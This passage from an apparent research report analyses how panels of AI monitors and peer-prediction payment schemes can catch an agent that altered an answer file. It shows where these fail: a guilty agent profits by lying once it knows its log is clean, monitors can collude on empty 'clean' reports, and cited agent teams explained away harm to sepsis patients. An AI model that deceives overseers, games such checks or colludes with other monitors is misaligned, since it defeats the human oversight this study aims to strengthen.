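A panel often beats its average member. If the overseer knows which model is best, though, the panel is worth the trouble only when it beats that model, which happens less often. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from 30 models and scored each on difficult multiple-choice questions. A majority vote beat the trio's best member in only 10% of cases. The figure rose to 19% when Kim identified the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which is closer to what an overseer could do.

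In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they outvoted whichever model was right.

An aggregator can recover some of this if it has more information about the judges. In one case reported in *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the most common answer from a set of models was right 73.7% of the time and the best model 78.8%. A selector that had learned from other questions which model to trust reached 79.7%, still far below the 90.3% of questions that at least one model got right. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked fifteen models to forecast events and used earlier questions to learn how to weight them. The learned weights tended to be larger for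 models whose errors were unlike the others', and had almost no relation to each model's accuracy. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the learned weights reduced the average squared error substantially, from 0.313 to 0.241, though always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, obtain the further information by experiment. They prove that judges' scores alone may not show whether the judges agree because an answer is good or because they all like, say, long answers. In a simple model, both explanations can produce the same distribution of scores, however many items the judges score. They therefore gave judges pairs of texts that differed in length, formatting or order but were meant to be equally good. Any change in score pointed to a bias, which their method then discounted. Across six datasets of yes-or-no and preference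 judgements, the method improved on the best existing one by up to 5.3 points, though it did slightly worse on one dataset.

The mix of models matters too. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations for checking product labels were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but together they still beat every individual judge. Errors were much more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of independent votes on RewardBench roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote on a second dataset, which covered safety, but on RewardBench a panel of just three leading models from different companies was more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language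 Models Help?*, found that a varied panel beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of matched quality.

Chen also points out that when a method picks one of the models' own answers, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together, because this rate can differ between two panels with equally accurate members and identical correlations.

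### Misreading evidence and lacking it

A panel's members can err together for two reasons. One is correlated misreading, where the evidence contains the answer but the monitors misinterpret it in the same way. The other is missing evidence, where even the best reading of everything they have gives the wrong verdict. Adding a monitor trained in a different way may help with the first problem, but not with the second, because no monitor can find a trace of the decisive fact in a log that doesn't contain one.

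It may be impossible to tell from the votes which fault is present. In the earlier panel that shares evidence, the evidence misleads in one case out of ten and each member reads it correctly 80% of the time. A second panel might have a complete record that always settles the question, but one record in ten contains a passage that most current models misunderstand. Each member is right only 20% of the time on those records and 80% on the rest. In both panels, each member is right 74% of the time, the error correlation is 0.17, and the majority's accuracy approaches 90% as the panel grows. Every combination of right and wrong votes also has the same probability in both, so no analysis of the votes can distinguish the panels, even when the correct answers are known. Replacing the models might fix the second panel but could not help the first.

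A ceiling below 100% therefore doesn't prove that evidence is missing. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives such a ceiling from a common statistical model of correlated errors, in which each AI model's tendency to err on an item has a part shared by all the models and a part of its own. If each model has accuracy α and the correlation between these tendencies is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 74% and ρ at about 0.25, the limit is again a 10% error rate.

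To separate the two faults, a test has to vary the models and the evidence independently:

| | New models, same evidence | Same models, fuller evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated misreading | Accuracy rises if the new models read differently | Accuracy rises only if the fuller record is easier to read |
| Missing evidence | Accuracy cannot pass the ceiling | Accuracy rises if the models can use what has been added |

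A test's designer can also calculate the highest score the evidence allows, which would be 90.2% if the runs followed the numbers in the answer-file example. A panel that scored 86% would then be losing 9.8 points to missing evidence and 4.2 points to misreading, and new models could recover only the points lost to misreading.

Studies that change only the models cannot separate the two faults. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 items about cancer treatment and compared the models' rate of agreement with the number of additional items each new model got right. Models that agree and add little are redundant, while models that disagree and still add little share a blind spot. Either fault could cause the blind spot, and only changing the evidence would show which one did.

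*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used three copies of the same model and varied which documents each copy saw. The copies forecast 375 events, with up to 30 documents per question. They were right 77.9% of the time when they shared half the documents and divided the rest among themselves, and 75.7% of the time when each copy saw every document. The panel as a whole had the same documents in both conditions, so the gain of about eight questions must have come from using them better. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) found a similar benefit when the documents were too long for any one agent to read in full. Neither result shows what a panel could do about a document that none of its members has.

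Douven comes closer by comparing the models' forecasts with prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events. On 208 questions, the models' average had 2.7 times the squared error of the market's closing price, which reflected news from after the models' training. The later news explains only part of the gap, because each model still had 1.6 to 2.6 times the error of the market price on the date its own training data ended. Even on that date, traders may have known things that were never in the training data.

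Benchmarks for AI judges mostly measure how often judges misread, because the items usually include everything a judge needs to answer. In the language inference tests, the human annotators saw the same sentences as the judges. In many tests of monitors, the text given to the monitor contains the misbehaviour. A varied panel's high score on such items shows that it reads well, but doesn't help much in predicting how it will do when the log starts too late to include the decisive fact.

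A test can miss the effect of missing evidence if its labels come from the same evidence the judges read. Suppose human reviewers labelled the 1,000 runs in the answer-file example by reading the late log as well as possible. They would mislabel the 98 runs in which the log is misleading, and a perfect reader of the log would then score 100% instead of 90.2%. A proper test needs labels from another source, such as a copy of the answer file that the designer saved before the run.

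In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose the best of four candidates, and only the evidence it saw varied. With all the evidence, it was right 92.5% of the time. In another condition, each of five copies saw the four facts that favoured a wrong candidate but only two of the six that favoured the right one. Their vote was right 7.7% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and increasing the vote to thirty such answers lowered its accuracy to 1%. Between them the five copies had every fact they needed, but the vote combined only their conclusions.

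## When one honest monitor holds the fact

In the answer-file example, one of five monitors may have kept a copy of the original file while the other four have only the late log. The panel then holds the decisive fact and could be right every time. If it still gets the answer wrong, the fault lies in the aggregation rule or in how the monitors discussed the case.

### How a majority vote discards the copy

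If the four monitors read the log without mistakes, they always agree, and their four votes decide every case. Whenever the log is misleading, they outvote the monitor with the copy four to one. The panel is therefore right 90.2% of the time, the same as if nobody had kept a copy.

Acting on any single alarm would work better here. In 1,000 runs, it would catch all 100 alterations and make only 18 false accusations. But if each of the four misreads one log in twenty, at least one of them raises a false alarm on 19% of clean logs, and the overseer cannot tell from the votes which alarm is based on a copy.

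### Weighting votes by log-odds

Another remedy is to give better monitors more weight. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights for a choice between two verdicts in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If monitor i is right with probability pᵢ, its vote should have the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that the monitor is right. The overseer adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side.

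This follows from Bayes' rule. A vote from a monitor that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds of its verdict by 99, and a vote from one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the votes are conditionally independent, the overseer can multiply these factors together, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The side with more total weight is therefore more probable, and no rule can do better than picking the more probable verdict.

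When eleven independent monitors that are each right 60% of the time agree, they multiply the odds in favor of their answer by 1.5¹¹, or about 86. A single monitor that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99, so it outweighs eleven of these monitors but not twelve, which multiply the odds by about 130.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, make the usual assumptions that the votes are independent and the two verdicts are equally likely at the start. They regard only independence as a serious restriction, because an overseer can easily estimate unequal starting odds and allow for them. In the answer-file example, the odds start at 1 to 9 against an alteration, which offsets part of the expert's advantage. A 99% monitor that reports an alteration then outweighs five 60% monitors but not six.

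An overseer who sets each monitor's weight from its overall accuracy can reach the wrong conclusion. A perfect reader of the late log is right 90.2% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.22, while a monitor that is right 99% of the time gets 4.60. Three log readers would therefore outvote the monitor with the copy. They shouldn't, because their reports on the same log should count only once and most of their accuracy comes from the rarity of alterations. A clean log multiplies the odds of an alteration by only 0.82, while a report of a changed file from a 99% reliable holder multiplies them by 99. Together these raise the probability of an alteration from 10% to 90%, however many monitors have read the clean log.

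### Why the overseer may not know whom to weight

In practice the overseer has to estimate each monitor's reliability from past cases. According to Berend and Kontorovich, no rule is best for every possible set of true reliabilities, so the overseer must choose between cautious and bold estimates. They study a cautious rule for short track records, which weights each monitor by its past accuracy minus one half. Even if the past accuracies were exactly right, the 99% monitor would outweigh only four 60% monitors under this rule, compared with eleven under the optimal rule. They note that the cautious rule cannot exploit a single outstanding expert as the optimal one does.

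The bold alternative puts past accuracy directly into the log-odds formula, which gives infinite weight to any monitor with a perfect record. A monitor that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect record over 20 cases. Distinguishing it from a 99% monitor takes a long history, because the better monitor rarely makes mistakes from which to estimate its error rate.

A long history can also point to the wrong monitor if reviewers settled the past cases by reading the late log. A monitor that always had a copy of the file would then look less reliable than one that read the log perfectly.

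Even accurate records may not help. A monitor that holds the decisive fact in one run because it happened to keep a copy may have nothing special in the next. The copy deserves the weight, but the overseer learns about it only if the monitor reports its evidence along with its verdict.

No weighting of verdicts can correct the error when every monitor is misled by its share of the evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each votes "guilty" because they see two incriminating facts and only one exonerating fact, so every weighting gives "guilty". If they shared all their evidence, they would see three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones.

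### Hidden profiles in groups of people

Psychologists call a task like this a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by sharing facts that single members hold. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion would bring out the unshared facts. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. The other two each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

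In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and different members received different pairs. Together, the four members still had A's full profile, and the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might know things they did not. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the divided groups, individual support for A was slightly lower after the discussion than before it.

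Stasser and Titus explain this by noting that a fact comes up in discussion if at least one person remembers and mentions it, so facts known to more people are more likely to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it 30% of the time, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, and one known to a single member comes up only 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and in a hidden profile most of them start out preferring the wrong option.

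Later experiments found much the same. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups mentioned far more common than unique information, a difference of about two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups with a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, the same analysis found that groups communicating by computer did no better or worse than groups meeting in person.

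### Hidden profiles in groups of language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts all four have make two towns, one reached by a bridge and the other by a tunnel, look better than a hill. Each agent also has one fact the others lack, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents must combine these facts to see that the hill is the safe choice.

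Across 15 models, groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best group, made of copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. Low scores before discussion were expected, because Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents with partial facts usually failed it. The important result is that discussion raised them so little. Larger groups also gained less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less than one, though the tasks differed by group size.

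To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gave one or two facts and a reason against the leading option, then voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
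| The system posted everything each agent knew in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything worked less well. On three tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 47%, while an agent with full information reached 73%. Li and colleagues also told one of the four agents to argue against the others. This roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

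The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share information more readily. But better reasoning may not be enough, because neither a model's size nor its skill at solving the tasks on its own reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) try to repair the discussion while it is under way. After each message, every agent states how probable it finds each answer. A controller then decides whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification or request a new fact. It sends challenges and requests for clarification to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least. Across twelve models, this method beat fixed speaking orders and unstructured discussion, and it sometimes beat giving every agent all the facts. It seems well suited to cases where one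 agent alone holds the decisive fact, because that agent would usually be the furthest from the average.

### What carries over to a single holder

In a hidden profile, several members usually hold different unique facts, and none can see the right answer alone. The monitor with the copy has an easier task because it already knows the answer and only has to state its fact and be believed. The results for forced disclosure therefore suggest that much of the problem would disappear if the overseer asked every monitor what it had seen before asking what it had concluded.

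Being alone is a disadvantage, though. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members for one candidate and one member for another, and the lone member's candidate never won. All seven groups that chose candidate A despite divided information had started with at least two members in favour. But the students were judging candidates' merits, which nobody could prove, whereas the monitor with the copy can show it to the others, and anyone can compare the two files.

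*How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, simulates juries whose members do believe one another. Twelve jurors take turns mentioning reasons at random, and every juror accepts and remembers each one. When only one subgroup had access to strong evidence of innocence, a jury needed only three members of that subgroup to do about as well as the best juries in the other simulations. Requiring unanimity worked better than majority rule because the jurors kept talking and more reasons came out. This advantage depends on jurors changing their minds only when they hear new reasons.

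### Agreement without new evidence

AI judges do not behave like those jurors. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies judge whether computer programs were correct. Each model first judged alone, then decided again in three further rounds, each time after seeing the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning.

On 291 programs that Shu could follow throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the verdicts that judges changed in that round, 96.3% moved towards the majority they had just seen. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew the finding and cited the majority's opinion instead of anything in the code.

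Through discussion, an overseer mainly loses the warning that dissent provides. Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, all unanimously. An overseer who sent every split verdict to a human would have caught two thirds of the errors before the discussion and none afterwards. Dissent is often worth checking. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that when three models split two to one, the minority was right about a quarter of the time.

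Pressure from the other judges explains only part of the change. When Shu asked judges to look carefully again without showing them the others' verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in a full discussion. The 291 programs were also easier than average, because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's answer was unreadable, and this happened more often on disputed programs. Across all 600 programs, the judges were initially unanimous on only 25%.

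None of Shu's judges had a private fact, since they all read the same code. A monitor with a copy of the answer file has better reason to stand firm than a judge who has merely read the code differently, but the experiment does not show whether it would. Shu came closer to the case of a lone holder by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests, evidence the judges lacked. This corrected the majority on two programs before discussion but never changed a verdict afterward, because a single vote can decide a majority only when the other six are evenly split.

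The overseer should record each monitor's verdict and evidence before that monitor sees any other's, and should keep that record. The monitors can still discuss the case, but the overseer will know which ones disagreed at the start and can ask why.

### When someone notices and nobody acts

A holder may also keep quiet because reporting the problem seems to be someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of AI agents that were building software. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under a limit, but it couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Either a single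 agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

The teams' programs usually missed more cases than a single agent's. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two less capable models. More capable models did not always have a larger gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

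Another model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When an agent in a team discovered this, it was more likely than a single agent to explain the harm away, leave it to someone else or ignore it. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate was 24 points higher than teams'. After allowing for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. These behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task.

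Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement, which also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, raised it by 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, or to pass concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either.

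These agents were all versions of Claude building software, so the result may not transfer directly to panels of monitors. But it suggests that an overseer should make one monitor responsible for the final verdict and let it open files and question the others, though that monitor still has to find out who holds the copy.

### The surprisingly popular answer

An overseer who collects verdicts before any discussion can also ask each monitor to predict how the others will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, even if it is in the minority. Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to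 say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted.

Suppose one monitor in twenty reports an alteration, and the other nineteen expect 2% of the panel to do so. The dissenter, who knows the truth, expects 5%, so the average prediction is 2.15%. The actual share is 5%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule picks "altered" even though 95% of the panel voted the other way. The rule's advantage over log-odds weights is that it needs no record of who was right in the past.

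To see why this can work, imagine a very large panel in which 5% of monitors report an alteration when there was one, and 1.7% do so by mistake when there was not. A monitor that has seen only a clean log puts the chance of an alteration at 8.3%, so it expects a share of

0.083 × 5% + 0.917 × 1.7% ≈ 2%.

Each monitor's prediction is an average of the two possible shares, weighted by how likely it thinks each situation is, so it must lie between 1.7% and 5%. The actual share is above the average prediction if the agent altered the answers and below it if the agent did not. This holds only if the monitors answer honestly and know how the panel tends to vote in each situation.

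In a panel of twenty, a single mistaken vote is also 5% of the total. If mistakes are independent, at least one would occur in 29% of honest runs with a clean log, and in those runs the rule would find the agent guilty. With so few monitors, a surprisingly popular answer is better treated as a reason to ask the dissenter for its evidence.

If no monitor has a copy, the rule can't tell whether the agent altered the answers. Suppose a very large panel reads a clean log, and each member has a one-in-twenty chance of misreading it and reporting an alteration, so about 5% report one. The members who read the log correctly expect about that share, while those who misread it expect far more, so the average prediction is about 7%. The rule picks "not altered" because fewer members reported an alteration than the panel predicted. But a clean log would lead to the same votes and predictions whether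 or not the agent had altered the answers.

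## Peer prediction: paying for reports that others can corroborate

The surprisingly popular answer uses monitors' predictions of one another to choose a verdict, while peer prediction uses similar predictions to set rewards. Each party's reward depends on how well its report helps predict the other parties' reports, so the overseer can reward honesty without knowing the truth. Economists developed peer prediction for tasks such as peer grading and online reviews, where checking every answer would cost too much.

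Honest observers of the same thing tend to make related observations, and peer prediction relies on this. If two students mark an essay carefully, one mark is a good guide to the other, whereas a mark chosen at random is no guide.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely those answers were. The procedure runs as follows:

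1. Pick one participant as the source and another as the target.
2. Show the expert the question and a few of the target's earlier answers, and compute the probability it gives to the answer the target actually gave.
3. Compute that probability again after also showing the expert the source's answer, along with the source's own earlier answers.
4. Give the source the score log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
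5. Repeat for every pair of participants and every expert, and add up each participant's scores as a source.

A positive score means the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The target earns nothing in that round, but participants don't know which role they are playing. The overseer can also pay the expert the sum of the two logarithms. On average, this payment is highest when the expert gives its true probabilities.

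The incentive theorem assumes that each participant has a personal answer that only it knows, and that everyone, including the experts, has the same beliefs (the shared prior) about how these answers are correlated. If participants and experts each want the highest average score, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being dishonest alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score.

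The proof has two parts. If only the source changes its answers, the expert misinterprets them and on average predicts the target no better than before. If everybody changes their answers and the expert adjusts, the source's average score is the mutual information between the changed answers. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot exceed the mutual information between the original answers.

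Real models are unlikely to have the same prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for priors that differ by a bounded amount and all come from the same population. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts.

Peer prediction can affect a model's behaviour even if the model does not care about payment. Qiu and colleagues use the scores as a training signal, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

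### Experiments with weak experts

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore the accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used its scores to build 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answer.

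This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on an AI judge's ratings, whether the judge was the same small model or one with 7 billion parameters.

A second set of experiments measured how well scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges had between 0.135 and 7 billion. AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to weak experts relying more on participants' answers than experts that can solve the question themselves. A misleading answer therefore worsens a weak expert's prediction more and earns a lower score.

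In a further test, Qiu and colleagues found that scores tracked correctness less well with a larger expert. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher under the larger expert. An AI judge of that size reached 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a few tasks with known answers.

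The mix of participants also affected the scores. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one of the four participants was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert did better, and on the whole a participant gained by switching to honesty even when the other three deceived.

The deception tests used models from 2024 or earlier. A more important limit for this report is that no participant had to report something the others had no way to find out. All the participants saw the same questions, and the honest ones could often work out the answers themselves.

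### What an uncorroborated truth earns

Suppose the agent in the answer-file example is the source, and the target is a monitor that reads the late log without mistakes. The monitor reports "altered" if it finds a trace and "not altered" otherwise. The expert knows the numbers in the example but has not seen the log, so before hearing from the agent, it expects the monitor to report "not altered" with probability 96.2%.

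First let the agent report only "altered" or "not altered". If the expert takes the answer as honest, it lowers the chance of a clean log to 80% after "altered" and raises it to 98% after "not altered". Suppose the agent did alter the file and the log turns out to be clean. With natural logarithms, the scores are

truth: log(0.80 / 0.962) ≈ −0.18

lie: log(0.98 / 0.962) ≈ +0.02.

Telling the truth scores worse because the truth made the expert less confident that the monitor would give the report it did. The other possible scores show when this matters.

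| Agent's report | Log is clean | Log has a trace | Average for an agent that altered the file and cannot tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Altered" | −0.18 | +1.66 | +0.18 |
| "Not altered" | +0.02 | −0.64 | −0.11 |

An agent that does not know what the log contains does better by telling the truth, because the large reward when a trace turns up outweighs the small loss when none does. The theorem holds for this agent, even though it alone knows about the alteration. But the agent in the example knows which commands it ran after logging began, so it can often tell whether it left a trace. If it knows the log is clean, it knows that lying will score higher. Similarly, an innocent agent that knows of a false trace would score higher by confessing.

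The theorem assumes that a participant's answer contains everything it knows, which is false here. The theorem averages over whatever a participant cannot see, but the agent can see the log. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023), from which Qiu and colleagues adapted their method, describes a similar failure in schemes that learn from many tasks how reviewers' ratings correlate. A reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic can foresee that the others will dislike it, and so has a reason to misreport.

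Now let the agent report both what it did and what the log contains. Whichever answer it gives about the file, a truthful report of a clean log makes the expert certain that the monitor will report "not altered". Both answers therefore earn

log(1 / 0.962) ≈ 0.04.

The agent earns all of this for describing the log and none of it for revealing what it did. In terms of mutual information, with T for the monitor's report, L for the log and X for the truth about the file,

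I(T; X, L) = I(T; L) + I(T; X | L),

and the last term is zero because the monitor's report depends only on the log. If the monitor sometimes misreads the log, the amount changes slightly but the tie remains.

Every assumption of the theorem can hold in this second case. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees only that a lie will not score higher, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the truth. To make honesty strictly better, Schoenebeck and Yu add a condition called stochastic relevance, which requires that any two different observations by the source sometimes lead the expert to different predictions of the target's report. "Altered, clean log" and "not altered, clean log" always lead to the same prediction, so an agent with even a slight outside reason to hide the alteration would lie.

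An honest monitor with the only copy of the original file faces the same scores if its peers have read only the log. If it can report only a verdict, reporting what it knows lowers its score. If it can also report the log, it can mention the copy but gains nothing by doing so. This changes if the target also has a copy. Suppose the target reports the truth 99% of the time. In a run where it reports "altered", the monitor scores about +2.2 for "altered" and about −2.4 for "not altered".

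### Bayesian truth serum

An older scheme, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, needs no separate expert. In Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other, the information score, is

log(actual share giving your answer / share that another person predicted).

This part pays people for giving surprisingly popular answers. Prelec proved that, with infinitely many participants, honesty is an equilibrium that pays better than any other, except those in which people just swap the labels. The proof assumes that participants have the same prior and observe the world in the same way, with conditionally independent observations. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that the scheme doesn't work for participants who differ in kind.

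The agent is a different kind of reporter from the monitors that read the log. Suppose it joins the earlier very large panel with a clean log, in which 5% of members report an alteration but members predict a higher share on average. The agent's information score averages about −0.14 if it truthfully reports "altered" and about +0.03 if it lies.

### Side bets and the cost of weak correlation

The case of an agent that cannot tell what the log contains has been studied much more. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, considered a seller who does not know what bidders would pay, while each bidder knows something about the others. They showed that, under certain conditions, the seller can use this knowledge to earn as much on average as if every bidder's valuation were known. The seller does this by combining the auction with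 lotteries whose outcomes depend on the other bidders' reports.

A bet on the log does the same job in the answer-file example. Suppose that getting away with the lie "not altered" is worth G to the agent. The overseer requires any agent that reports "not altered" to accept a bet, in which it wins G/9 if the log is clean and loses 49G/9 if there is a trace. For the honest agent the bet is worth, on average,

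0.98 × G/9 − 0.02 × 49G/9 = 0,

and for the liar

0.80 × G/9 − 0.20 × 49G/9 = −G.

An honest agent breaks even on this bet on average, while a liar's expected loss cancels the gain from lying, G. With a slightly larger bet, lying would lose money on average. In general, if a trace appears with probability p₁ after an alteration and p₀ otherwise, the agent must lose G(1 − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀) when the trace appears. This amount grows without limit as the two probabilities get closer.

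| Chance of a trace after an alteration | Chance without one | Loss if a trace appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 5.4 G |
| 3% | 2% | 98 G |
| 2.1% | 2% | 980 G |
| 2% | 2% | No bet works |

*Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* (Arya, Demski and colleagues, 2009) gives the payments for a simple auction of this kind. Two bidders each have a high or low valuation, and the valuations match with probability p. A low bidder who loses to a high one still pays p(1 − p)/(2(2p − 1)) times the difference between the valuations. If that difference is 10, the loser pays 0.56 when p is 0.9, 6 when p is 0.6 and 62 when p is 0.51.

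Cremer and McLean themselves doubted that sellers in real auctions do this well. They suggested that the cost of gathering information may lead sellers to choose simpler auctions. McLean and Postlewaite report the common criticism that bidders may be unable to pay such large sums, or may dislike large risks too much to accept a bet that is fair only on average. An overseer who uses scores to train a model can assign any number, but a huge penalty would be a poor training signal if a false trace caused it to fall on some honest runs.

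Once the agent knows that the log is clean, larger payments do not help, because it expects the same reports from the monitors whether or not it altered the file. Any bet on those reports is therefore worth the same to a liar as to an honest agent. McLean and Postlewaite's result that rewards can make bidders honest does not apply to this agent, because it requires beliefs that vary with what a bidder has seen. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that such failures are more common than Cremer and McLean's result suggests. Full extraction requires that players' beliefs about one another determine what they themselves want. Heifetz and Neeman show that if a set of priors is closed under mixing and contains at least one prior in which this fails, full extraction is impossible for typical priors in the set. Guilty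 and innocent agents that have both seen a clean log are an example, because they have the same beliefs about the monitors but want the overseer to reach opposite conclusions.

### When everyone agrees on an empty answer

Even when monitors can corroborate one another, honest reporting is only one way for them to coordinate. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction always has uninformative equilibria too. If the other monitors' reports don't depend on what they have seen, a careful report predicts theirs no better than a careless one. Reading the log takes effort, so monitors may do better by agreeing to report "clean" every time.

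Defenders reply that a well-designed payment makes honesty more profitable. The payment in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) rewards monitors for agreeing on the same task and subtracts how often their reports on different tasks agree. Monitors that always report "clean" agree just as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they earn zero. The score that Qiu and colleagues use has the same effect, because a source cannot improve the prediction of an answer that never changes.

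Gao and colleagues object that this defence assumes each participant sees only one thing. Students marking an essay can see its length at a glance and could mark by that instead. Similarly, monitors could report a trace whenever a run has an odd number. The table shows the average payment per report under each rule if honest monitors independently misread one log in twenty.

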